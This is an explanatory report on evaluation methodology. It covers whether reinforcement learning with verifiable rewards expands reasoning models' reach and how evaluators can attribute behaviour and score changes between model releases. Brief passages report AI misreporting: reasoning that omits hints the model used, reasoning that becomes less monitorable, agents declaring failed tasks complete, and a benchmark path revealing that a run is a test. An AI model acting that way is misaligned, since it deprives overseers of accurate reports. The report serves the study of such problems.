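Much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model new solutions or concentrates its attempts on those it could already reach.

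Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, can tell these apart. Take an invented benchmark of three problems, with these success rates per attempt:

| Model | Problem A | Problem B | Problem C | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 0% | 11% | 66% |
| Training only concentrates | 90% | 10% | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Training concentrates and loses B | 90% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 33% |
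| Training adds C | 90% | 10% | 2% | 34% | 100% |

The three trained models score almost the same with one attempt. If training only concentrates probability on solutions the base model can already find, the trained model's curve starts higher and the base model's catches up as the number of attempts, k, grows. If training also makes the model lose some of those solutions, the curves cross. If it adds new solutions, the trained model's curve stays above the base model's at large k.

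Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models scored higher than their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

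Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems, because a base model with hundreds of attempts may hit the right number by luck. On GSM8K, the school mathematics set, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were five of six and four of six. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because code rarely passes a full set of tests by accident.

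They also checked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. The base model gave those solutions about the same probability as its own more typical answers. This check covered only two AIME problems, so it is thin evidence.

Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast produced a curve that stayed above the base model's throughout. A release that combines distillation with reinforcement learning can therefore gain reach even if reinforcement learning adds none.

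### Counting only answers with valid reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that pass@k gives base models credit for lucky answers. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, are correct. The earlier example had two successes in five runs and a pass@2 of 0.7. If one of those successes rested on flawed reasoning, CoT-Pass@2 would be 1 − C(4, 2)/C(5, 2), or 0.4.

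They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a copy trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every k up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The benefit was less apparent on two easier sets, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for correct answers might favour valid reasoning. Suppose valid reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 30%, and the model reasons validly in 40% of attempts. The average reward is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.54. Valid attempts average 0.36 above that and flawed ones 0.24 below, so training makes valid reasoning more common. But this doesn't settle the dispute, because training could just be increasing the frequency of valid solutions the base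 model already reaches.

The case for new solutions therefore depends on the gap measured at large k, which depends on the judge. An 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, graded each solution several times. The researchers report results under three rules, which accept a solution if any, most or all of its verdicts are favourable. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 20% of flawed solutions and its verdicts are independent. With three verdicts, the "any" rule accepts 49% of flawed solutions, the majority rule 10%, and the "all" rule 1%. Verdicts from one model are not independent, however, so voting removes fewer errors than these figures suggest.

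Wrongly accepted solutions would probably help the base model, because its correct answers more often rest on flawed reasoning. Those errors would narrow the gap, which makes the remaining gap more convincing. Wrongly rejected solutions could widen it, because the judge requires reasoning to be complete as well as accurate and may mark down a base model that skips steps. Wen and colleagues checked some verdicts by hand, but they compared only a few models. Deng and colleagues inspected a random sample of solutions and found that valid reasoning supported most correct answers, especially at larger k. Lucky answers inflate pass@k, but it is unclear whether they explain most of the crossing.

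### Later results

Later studies suggest that models both gain and lose solutions during training. Deng and colleagues gave three related models 640 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems. Each model solved some problems that another could not. A distilled model solved more problems than its base model, but subsequent reinforcement learning did not raise pass@k any further.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of diversity to continued training on problems the model can already solve. During training, the model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already almost 100%. More training on that problem can't extend what the model can solve, but it still narrows the model's range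 of solutions.

Their experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B fit this account. Early in training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. Between epochs 5 and 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training problems), average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. The narrowing therefore seems to depend on how developers train the model.

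Part of the early gain in pass@1 evidently came from the model learning where to put its answer, rather than from better reasoning. When a correct answer was accepted in any marked box, instead of only in one required place, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark.

The pattern may differ for agents. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching, then tested it on 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first. After training, pass@1 fell slightly, while pass@64 rose from 77% to 81%. The agent also tried slightly more distinct search sequences per question (45.5 in 64 runs, up from 40.1), so training had not narrowed its search.

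Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded the agent's capability. They base this on five questions gained and one lost, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The base model may also have been able to solve the five gained questions, since an agent with a 1% chance of success per attempt fails all 64 attempts about half the time.

Two further studies disagree with each other. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports crossing curves for Qwen3-14B. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), Bangera and Gupta followed the small model OLMo-2-1B through 13 training checkpoints on GSM8K and found gains at both ends of the curve.

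| Study | Model | Change in pass@1 (points) | Pass@k at the largest k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues (MATH-500, GRPO training) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +13.0 | 96.2% → 93.0% (k = 256) |
| *What Broke & Why* | Qwen3-14B | +2.1 | 66.7% → 63.3% (k = 64) |
| Bangera and Gupta | OLMo-2-1B | +3.3 | 94.5% → 96.9% (k = 256) |
| Zhai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −2.8 | 77% → 81% (k = 64) |

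The drop for Qwen3-14B may be tiny. Its two percentages equal 20 and 19 out of 30, so on a 30-problem test they would differ by one problem. Bangera and Gupta read their result as evidence that the knowledge was in the model from the start. That is fair for the 94.5% of problems the model could already solve, but the rise to 96.9% is what we would expect if the model had gained new solutions.

Reinforcement learning in these studies mostly made models more reliable on problems they could already solve, while adding some solutions and losing others. All the models are open and have at most 32 billion parameters, because isolating the effect of training requires the same model before and after it. Successive commercial models differ in much more than their reinforcement learning. AISI found that reach rose on all six of its benchmarks across Claude and GPT generations, so the narrowing seen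 here doesn't necessarily apply to commercial models.

An evaluator can check for narrowing between two releases by listing the tasks that the old one solved and the new one fails. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends this check for a base model and its trained copy.

### Whether the text reflects what determined the answer

Reasoning text influences answers, since the model's accuracy changed when Feng and colleagues removed a failed branch. But the text can still leave out what mattered most. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) added hints to questions and examined the cases where the model evidently used them. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in about 25% of those cases and in DeepSeek R1's in about 39%. In the rest, a grader reading the text would have seen an apparently independent solution.

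A rising pass rate can also be a poor guide to the quality of a model's reasoning during training. After 180 steps of Wen and colleagues' own training run, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flaws, according to the judge.

Bangera and Gupta planted errors in solutions and trained probes to detect them from the model's internal values. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 checkpoints, with no clear change. Another probe distinguished early checkpoints from late ones at the final answer (0.93) but hardly at all during the reasoning steps. This fits the view that training changed which answer the model gave more than how it recognised mistakes. However, the model is very small, its accuracy rose by only three points, and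 simple probes can miss changes that more complex ones would find.

The written reasoning may also become less informative from one version to the next. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than before, meaning that it shows readers less about what the model is doing. If Astra's text contained fewer abandoned ideas than its predecessor's, the model might have abandoned fewer ideas or written fewer of them down.

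### When to claim cleaner reasoning

An evaluator can claim that a new version's written reasoning is cleaner if the full text is available for both versions and the new one contains fewer errors or abandoned steps on the same tasks. The grader must also agree with human labels about equally well on both versions, so the evaluator needs a labelled sample from each. If the new version's text is less monitorable or mentions planted hints less often, a fall in visible errors isn't enough to support the claim, because the model may still be making the errors without writing them down.

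If any of these conditions fails, the evaluator should rely on the action log instead. For example, if the new version provides only summaries of its reasoning but makes 30% fewer failed edits in the same harness, on the tasks both versions solve, the evaluator can accurately report "more direct actions". Reporting "cleaner reasoning" would mean guessing about text the evaluator has not seen. Even the full text shows only what the model wrote, so a claim about its internal computation would need separate evidence from inside the network.

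## Attributing a change in pass rate to a change in behaviour

Counts of retries, file reads and test runs from two versions' logs don't by themselves explain a difference in scores. Suppose the old version passes 60% of tasks, and the new one passes 70% and retries more. The extra retries may have produced the extra passes, or the new version may write better fixes and retry more for some unrelated reason, in which case it would pass 70% without the extra retries. The formula for first attempts and recoveries can't distinguish these cases, because it counts the passes that came after a failed attempt, not how many of those runs would have passed if the agent had worked differently.

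### Why simple comparisons mislead

Hard tasks cause both retries and failures, so retrying can look harmful even where it helps. In this invented example, an agent makes 200 runs:

| Tasks | Runs without a retry that pass | Runs with a retry that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hard | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All | 76 of 100 (76%) | 43 of 100 (43%) |

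On both easy and hard tasks, runs with a retry pass more often than runs without one. Over all tasks combined, they pass much less often, because most runs with a retry are on hard tasks. *Reveree* (2026), a study of agents on reverse-engineering challenges, found that repeated commands were one of the clearest signs of a failed run, but task difficulty alone could produce that link.

Looking only at passing runs leads to a different mistake. Suppose both versions solve 60 of 100 tasks at the first attempt and retry on the other 40. The old version's retries all fail, and half of the new version's succeed. None of the old version's 60 passing runs contains a retry, but 20 of the new version's 80 do. An evaluator who reads only passing runs would report that the new version retries more, although both versions retried on 40 tasks and only the success rate of those retries changed.

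A release also changes many traits at once. Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, had agents build the same web application 90 times and scored each result out of 42. The mean score rose only from 40.7 with Claude Opus 4.6 to 41.3 with Opus 4.7. But at high effort, the share of runs that packaged the application correctly on the first try rose from 5 of 26 to 18 of 24, while the share in which it failed to start on the local machine rose from 1 of 26 to 10 of 24. An evaluator who tracked only packaging could easily credit it with the rise in mean score, when several opposing changes produced that rise.

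Changes outside the model can also make a change in scores harder to attribute. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reports that after an update to a deployed agent, a score for structured behaviour improved but critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. The update included a rewritten audio component, and the recordings also had a defect. The scores can't show which of the two caused the additional failures. As a check on such explanations, the study also compares scores before and after the vendor launched a model version that the agent didn't use. A jump at that date would have to come from something other than the new version.

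The effect of a new model also depends on the harness. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing faulty online services, therefore attributes differences in agents' failures to the combination of model and harness, not to the model alone. In *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026), replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 4 Sonnet added 33.0 percentage points in the SWE-agent harness (from 33.6% to 66.6%) but only 17.4 in OpenHands (from 53.0% to 70.4%).

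The gap between harnesses shrank from 19.4 points to 3.8 and then 0.9 over three generations of Claude, which led to the conclusion that the harness matters less with each model generation. The trend is weaker than it looks, because the last gap compares a different pair of harnesses, and a third harness reached 76.8% with Claude 4 Sonnet, 10.2 points above SWE-agent.

### Run length and success

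Mehtiyev and Assunção tested the common finding that failed runs are longer than successful ones. They collected 9,374 runs from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, produced by 19 agents that combine eight harnesses with 14 language models. Each agent attempted all 500 tasks once, apart from a few missing runs. They used fixed rules to sort every step into one of 13 types that combine an action with its result, such as an edit that causes a syntax error or a test run that passes.

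They compared successful and failed runs in two ways:

| Held fixed | Allowed to vary | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | Task | Failed runs are longer for all 19 agents, by 14% to 112% |
| Task | Agent | Successful runs are longer on 63% of tasks, with averages of 44.0 and 39.6 steps |

The second comparison uses the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, and there the link reverses. The paper concludes that task difficulty explains the usual finding. All 19 agents took more steps on harder tasks, which supports this.

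The reversal doesn't mean that longer runs help. With the task fixed, the comparison is between different agents, and successful runs come more often from strong agents. If strong agents also take more steps, successful runs will be longer even if the additional steps achieve nothing. To separate the effect of run length from that of agent strength, an evaluator would need several runs of the same agent on the same task, and these data contain only one run per agent on each task.

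Runs of nearly equal length can also differ in behaviour and outcome. On a Django task with a one-line fix, Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions and GPT-4 took 36, both in SWE-agent. Claude made one edit, tested it several times and passed. GPT-4 caused 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed.

How an agent divides its steps had a steadier link with success:

| Habit | Correlation with pass rate across agents |
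| --- | --- |
| Steps before the first edit | +0.68 |
| Share of the first ten steps spent editing | −0.78 |
| Share of the run spent on validation | +0.50 |

Agents that read before editing and did more validation solved more tasks. In the six agents examined, these habits hardly changed with the size of the fix. For example, Claude 3 Opus edited immediately on every task, while Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands waited until about the ninth or tenth step. Task difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the three correlations.

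If an agent has the same habit on every task, an evaluator can't separate the habit's effect from that of the agent's other traits. Claude 3 Opus, which edits first and fails most, is several generations older than Claude Opus 4.5, which reads first and solves most tasks. Opus 4.5 would probably have solved more tasks even with the older model's habits. The correlations also come from only 19 agents, and the model Doubao, in the Trae harness, is a clear exception. It solved 78.5% of tasks, though only 0.1% of its steps were validation.

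Some failures had little to do with searching or retrying. Every agent failed the same 12 tasks whose official fixes change at most ten lines in one file. The best agent found the right file in all 12 and edited it in ten, but usually repaired the wrong part of the program. In one of these tasks, the plotting library matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution on some screens and saves the doubled value, so the resolution doubles again each time the user saves and reloads the figure. The agent tried to prevent the doubling by editing four display files, while the official fix corrects the saved value.

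### When the set of solved tasks changes

Like the average quality of passing runs, the average number of actions per success can change just because the new version solves different tasks. Suppose version A solves 60 of 100 tasks with 10 actions each. Version B solves the same 60 with 9 actions each, plus 20 harder tasks with 40 actions each.

| | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions on each of the 60 shared tasks | 10 | 9 |
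| Actions on each of the 20 harder tasks | not solved | 40 |
| Actions in all successful runs | 600 | 1,340 |
| Actions per success | 10 | 16.75 |

B averages 6.75 more actions per success than A, even though it uses fewer actions on every shared task. The shared tasks make up three quarters of B's successes and lower its average by 0.75. The other quarter are harder tasks, which each take 30 more actions than A's average and raise B's average by 7.5.

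Including failed runs can reverse the result again. If each version takes 50 actions on every task it fails, A uses 43.3 actions per success and B uses 29.3.

The mix of tasks also affects the types of failure. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), 44% of the runs that scored zero on one software system had broken its correct behaviour, compared with only 3% on another system, where most had failed to make the software faster. A model version that began to solve tasks on the first system would show fewer correctness errors overall, even if it worked as before on the second.

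### Comparing shared tasks

The simplest remedy is to compare the versions only on tasks that both solve, as McFadyen and colleagues did for token use. In the example above, this correctly gives 10 actions against 9. It is also the weakest remedy, because it leaves out the 20 newly solved tasks that raised B's pass rate.

The list of shared tasks is unreliable if it is based on only a few runs. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) tested a small coding agent on 128 tasks, and the agent failed 83 of them in all eight runs. Two modified versions of the agent together made eight more runs on each of those 83 tasks and solved seven at least once, in 10 of 664 runs. The modifications may not have caused these successes, because a task that an agent solves 10% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of staying unsolved in eight runs. The paper therefore doesn't count the seven as new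 abilities.

### Adjusting for difficulty

An evaluator can instead keep all tasks and adjust for their difficulty. *Last Step Matters* (2026) groups tasks by success rate over eight runs and checks whether a link holds within each group. Success rate is convenient, but it can come from the same outcomes the evaluator is trying to explain. For web tasks, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) measures difficulty by the smallest number of steps in a reference solution, which doesn't depend on how the tested agents behaved.

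*OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming in a game engine, uses regression:

pass = β × behaviour + task effect + model effect + error

The task effect accounts for whatever makes a task hard for every model, and the model effect accounts for whatever makes a model strong on every task. β then estimates how much the chance of passing changes with the behaviour. Even after this adjustment, runs that inspected more of the objects and scripts relevant to the task passed more often. Neither effect accounts for the match between particular models and tasks. For example, a model with detailed knowledge of one library may search less and pass more often on tasks about that library.

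Comparing runs of the same model on the same task removes it. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed about 7,000 runs in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. In 515 of 2,286 combinations of model and task (22.5%), some runs passed and others failed. *ScienceIDE* (2026) reports a similar share, 28%, for tasks based on scientific software. This comparison isn't possible for combinations where every run passed or every run failed.

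For each task, Lee listed the tools used in a majority of successful runs by other model families, then scored how much each run's tools overlapped with that list, from 0 to 1. On average, the overlap was 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed runs of the same model on the same task. Lee calls this a causal effect because the runs differ only through random sampling.

That rules out task difficulty and model strength as explanations. But the same randomness that changes an agent's choice of tools also changes the rest of the run, including the quality of its edits, and any of these differences could decide the outcome. Agents may even turn to unusual tools because their work has already gone wrong. The difference in overlap wasn't detectable in the first half of the runs and became significant only at the 75% mark.

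Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest overlap at that point would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points. As with picking attempts by their failed steps, this could work even if the unusual tools were only a sign that a run was going wrong and not the cause.

### Mediation analysis

Mediation analysis estimates how much of a gain came through one particular behaviour. Let Y(v, m) be the pass rate of version v if it retried as version m does. The total gain then has two parts:

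Y(new, new) − Y(old, old) = [Y(new, new) − Y(new, old)] + [Y(new, old) − Y(old, old)]

The first bracket is the indirect effect, which is what the new version gains by retrying in its own way instead of the old version's. The second is the direct effect, which covers everything else. If the new version scores 70% and the old one 60%, and the new one would score 67% with the old one's retries, then 3 of the 10 points came through retries.

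Nobody can observe Y(new, old). The evaluator has to estimate it, typically from runs in which the new version happened to retry about as much as the old one. The estimate is only as good as these assumptions:

- Nothing except the version differs between the two sets of runs. Using the same tasks and conditions takes care of this.
- Among runs of one version, no unmeasured factor affects both retries and success. An early wrong turn breaks this assumption, because it gives the agent more to retry and a lower chance of passing.
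- The new version has no other new trait that affects both. If it understands error messages better, it may retry more because it sees what to try next, and also succeed more for the same reason.
- The log parser counts retries equally well for both versions.

*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) randomly assigned runs to different ways of organising agents and measured how safe the results were. For four models, testing, discovering harm and attempting a fix accounted for 56% to 118% of the safety advantage of a single agent over a team. (A share above 100% means that the rest of the effect was negative.) The paper treats the total advantage as causal but not the shares, because the runs were assigned at random while the agents themselves chose whether to test and fix.

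A sensitivity analysis can show how much an explanation depends on its assumptions. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used students' number of attempts to explain better exam results, then calculated how the estimate would change if an unmeasured factor affected both attempts and results. Evaluators of agents could do the same for behaviour and pass rate. If a weak unmeasured factor would be enough to remove the indirect effect through behaviour, the evaluator shouldn't report that effect as an explanation.

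### Changing the behaviour directly

The most convincing test is to change the behaviour in both versions and see what happens to the gap. An evaluator could cap retries, for example by ending each run after its second failed attempt. Here are two possible results:

| | Old version | New version | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cap | 60% | 70% | 10 |
| With cap, first possible result | 55% | 56% | 1 |
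| With cap, second possible result | 55% | 65% | 10 |

In the first case, nearly all of the new version's lead depends on the retries that the cap removed. In the second, those retries help both versions equally, so they don't explain the lead.

The cap can distort the result in either direction. If the agent is told about it, it may check its first attempt more carefully, which hides part of the retries' contribution. If it isn't told, the harness may stop it halfway through a repair and leave the code broken, which overstates that contribution. Blocking only blind repeats is a less disruptive test. If neither score changes, the repeats contributed nothing.

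An evaluator can also remove test feedback by letting the agent run tests without seeing the results. If the gap between versions closes, the new version's advantage probably lies in how it uses test results; if the gap remains, it more likely lies in the code it writes before testing. However, agents may write their own scripts to get the missing results, or repeat the command because they assume it failed, which adds retries caused by the experiment itself.

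Another design keeps the number of attempts the same but clears the agent's memory between them. *SEAR* (2026) compared one long session with three short attempts on robot tasks. The short attempts did as well when the model succeeded early, and the long session did better only when a short attempt would have ended before the first success. An agent that improves during a long session may therefore be benefiting only from the extra time.

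To test exploration, the evaluator can limit how many lines of code the agent reads before its first edit. If the limit lowers the new version's pass rate more than the old version's, wider reading contributes to the new version's lead. Limiting the number of read commands would be less fair, because GPT-5.6 Sol can read 800 lines with one command. The line limit also has to cover search results, or agents will read the code through searches. The evaluator can also make an agent that usually edits at once read for ten steps first. A higher pass rate would be good evidence that reading first helps. An unchanged pass rate would be harder to interpret, because the agent may have opened irrelevant files to fill the ten steps.

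Mehta tried adding a behaviour by giving Opus 4.7 a browser tool to test the application it was building. The model used the tool in every run. The median cost rose by 42% at high effort and 68% at extra-high effort, but the score didn't improve. Most failures occurred when building or starting the application, where a browser can't help, so this result is compatible with the link between validation and success. But it does mean evaluators can't assume that more testing will raise a score.

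Raising the effort setting worked much better. Runs with no faults on the first try rose from 5 of 18 to 16 of 18. But when the prompt also contained a paragraph asking for polished design, only one of six runs at extra-high effort had no faults. The effect of an intervention can therefore depend on the rest of the setup.

### Restarting both versions from the same point

Two versions rarely fail in the same place, so a comparison of their retries mixes the skill of recovering with the difficulty of the situation. Giving both versions the same partial run removes that difference. Suppose they have these success rates:

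| Starting point | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean start | 50% | 65% |
| Just after the old version's first failed test | 20% | 40% |

Here the new version is better at recovering from the same position. If both versions had scored 20% from that position, the new version's gain would more likely come from making fewer or smaller mistakes earlier.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed the necessary method for a single agent in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They start a fresh copy of the test environment, repeat the recorded commands and check after each one that the output and files match the original run. The agent then receives the recorded messages up to a chosen point and continues with its remaining steps. Repeating this many times for each point gives the probability of success from there. The largest drop between consecutive points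 identifies the step that most reduced the agent's chance of passing.

They also used these probabilities to test whether language models can find the cause of a failure by reading the log. They asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each of 47 failed runs by a Qwen model. Only seven of the 188 answers named the step with the largest drop, and 26 reported no mistake. The models marked 95 distinct steps, and at 64 of them the measured probability didn't fall. Some of those 64 steps may still have been harmful, because with 16 continuations on each side, a real drop from 50% to 40% would go undetected about a third of the time. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't rely on a model's reading of the log to explain why a version failed.

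The method takes a lot of compute and works on only some tasks. Each failed run needed 331 continuations on average. The replay matched the original in 70 of 94 runs. The failed runs came from tasks with two to six successes in eight runs, and only 21 of the 150 tasks fell in that range.

Using the method to compare two versions adds a distortion, because at least one of them has to continue from messages it didn't write. It may handle them worse than its own, especially if the developer hides the reasoning behind them. The evaluator can check for this by restarting both versions from the new version's partial runs as well as the old version's. If the same version leads in both cases, familiarity with the messages is unlikely to explain its lead.

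### Fewer repeated steps without a higher score

In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) compared a model with a slightly altered copy. This avoids many of the problems of comparing two commercial releases. Their company, Abacus.AI, trained NVIDIA's open model Nemotron-3.5 on 1,590 successful runs by a stronger model. The training rewarded only the actions in those runs, while a penalty kept the model's reasoning close to the original. It changed the adjusted weights by about 0.003%.

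Storing a model rounds its weights, and the released copy's training took this rounding into account. A second copy had the same training data, order and settings, but ordinary training that ignored the rounding. Rounding erased about two thirds of the change in both copies.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the release scored 69.1% and the plain copy 63.5%. The paper's headline gain of 8.4 points compares the release with NVIDIA's published score of 60.7%. The original scored 63.3% in the researchers' own harness, so the like-for-like gain is 5.8 points. Even this may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose which stage of training to release partly by its results on the same benchmark.

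Claude Opus 5.5 checked runs for nine kinds of fault to find out what had changed. The check covered three runs of each model, both passes and failures, on 58 tasks that at least one model had failed at least once. Including passes gives every model the same mix of tasks. Looking only at failures would have biased the comparison against the release, because its remaining failures are on harder tasks. The ranges in the table come from the three individual runs and are rounded to whole numbers.

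| | Original | Plain copy | Release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks passed, of 89 | 56.3 | 56.5 | 61.5 |
| Failed tasks that the agent declared complete, of 89 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 19.8 |
| Reasoning tokens per call (median) | 2,144 | 2,001 | 2,055 |
| Runs that repeat a failed step | 45.4% (41–50) | 37.6% (32–43) | 36.8% (33–40) |
| Runs with poor or missing verification | 57.5% (52–62) | 61.3% (60–64) | 59.8% (57–64) |
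| Runs that lose earlier context | 21.3% (19–24) | 20.2% (16–24) | 19.0% (17–21) |
| Runs without any of the nine faults | 15.5% (14–17) | 17.9% (17–19) | 23.0% (21–26) |

The release repeated failed steps less often and had more faultless runs. Its ranges for verification, loss of context and the other individual faults overlapped the original's, so those differences could be run-to-run variation. The amount of reasoning per call hardly changed.

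The plain copy is good evidence that less repetition alone did not raise the score. It reduced repetition almost as much as the release did, but passed no more tasks than the original. Without the plain copy, a reader might have concluded that less repetition explained the higher score. Less repetition may still have helped in combination with something else that only the release learned.

The fall in false claims of completion doesn't separately explain the rise in pass rate either. Only a failed task can count as a false claim, so the number of false claims tends to fall whenever the pass rate rises.

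The evidence about individual behaviours is weaker than the evidence about the score. Even if two models behave identically, a given rate will be higher in all three runs of one model than in all three runs of the other about one time in ten. The researchers compared 13 rates this way, so about one would separate by chance. Three did, but one was a broader category that includes repetition. The plain copy's range for repetition also overlaps slightly with the original's. The judge reproduced 93% of its own decisions on a second reading of 20 failed runs with the result hidden, but nobody compared its labels with human ones on these runs.

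The training probably caused the higher score, because the harness and the starting model were the same. It is still unclear which change in behaviour produced the gain. Blocking repeated failed steps in the original model would directly test whether repetition was lowering its score.

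## Keeping a comparable record from release to release

The Nemotron study could test all its copies side by side in one harness, but an evaluator who follows a model family for several years can't do this, because providers retire old versions, tasks leak or become too easy, and the evaluator's own software changes. A tracking programme therefore has to store enough about each run to reanalyse it later, and repeat some old runs whenever the setup changes.

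### What to store for each run

| Field | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| Model | Exact identifier, provider, date and time |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, temperature, full prompt, token and time limits |
| Software | Versions of the harness, tools and test environment |
| Task | Identifier and revision of the task and its tests |
| Tokens | Input, cached input, output and reasoning tokens after every step |
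| Submissions | Every answer, when it came, its score and any feedback |
| Stop reason | Final answer, limit reached, refusal, server error or stopping rule |
| Trajectory | Every message, action and tool output, uncut |
| Labels | Each label from a parser or judge model, with that parser's or judge's version |

The full trajectory matters most because the evaluator can use it to recalculate every measure of behaviour for old versions whenever the parser improves.

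Tool output belongs in the record even when it looks like clutter. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) mentions that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, contained the folder name `/benchmark/`. An agent could infer from the name that it was being tested, and researchers noticed this only later.

Dubois and colleagues remove incomplete runs before the analysis in their worked example. That is reasonable for counting refusals, but a release record should keep those runs and their stop reasons. The archive should also stay private because it contains solutions to the tasks.

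### Model names and judges that change

Some model names point to whatever version is newest. The software developer Schmalbach gives an example of how this misleads. An experiment calls `model-x-latest` in January, the provider redirects the name in March, and the same code tests a different model in April. According to *Version Drift*, in the newsletter tairc, Google redirects its "latest" names this way, while OpenAI offers dated snapshots and Anthropic offers pinned identifiers.

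A dated model name is safer, but the provider can still withdraw the model or change how its servers run it, so the record needs both the identifier and the date of use. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), for example, lists `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, accessed in March 2026. Rerunning a few tasks every month is an inexpensive but crude check for silent changes. With 20 tasks and five runs each, a pass rate near 50% could move by almost 14 points by chance.

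The judge models that label behaviour in the logs also go out of date. Suppose 20% of runs contain a blind repeat in both versions. If the old judge detects 70% of them and its replacement detects 90%, the measured rate rises from 14% to 18% although the true rate is the same. Dubois and colleagues advise revalidating the whole setup whenever the judge changes. The evaluator can then run the new judge on the stored trajectories of every version in the comparison.

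Fixed rules don't avoid the problem. Dubois and colleagues first searched for refusals using the keywords "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but found that models worded refusals differently, especially across generations. Their language-model judge did much better, with 99.0% accuracy over four categories. The paper names GPT-5 as the judge but gives this result for Sonnet 4, so it isn't clear which model achieved it. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so accuracy could be much lower for unproductive searching.

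### A fixed panel and a rolling one

A tracking programme needs two panels of tasks. The fixed panel changes as little as possible, so that versions released years apart can be compared on the same tasks. The rolling panel adds new tasks at each release, chosen so that no earlier model can have seen them in training and the latest models can't yet solve them reliably. The two versions being compared attempt both panels. If the newer version gains on the fixed panel but not on the rolling one, it may have been trained on the old tasks, or it may have improved only at that kind of work.

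METR's task suite is mostly private but includes some public tasks. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), excluding the public tasks cuts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons change by 5% to 10%. This looks like leakage, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the drop came almost entirely from a few optimisation problems, a type of work at which Opus 4.6 also does well elsewhere.

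Rolling panels need constant work. METR doubled its number of long tasks in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the expanded suite as nearly saturated. Since May, METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

It helps to adapt the harness to a new model on a small, separate set of development tasks, as METR does before it starts the main test. Otherwise, the evaluator would be tuning the harness on the tasks that decide the score.

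### Overlap runs

When the tasks or the software change, the evaluator should run some models in both the old setup and the new one. For example, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) changed both at once. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, and it moved from METR's own evaluation software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. The table gives 50% time horizons in minutes.

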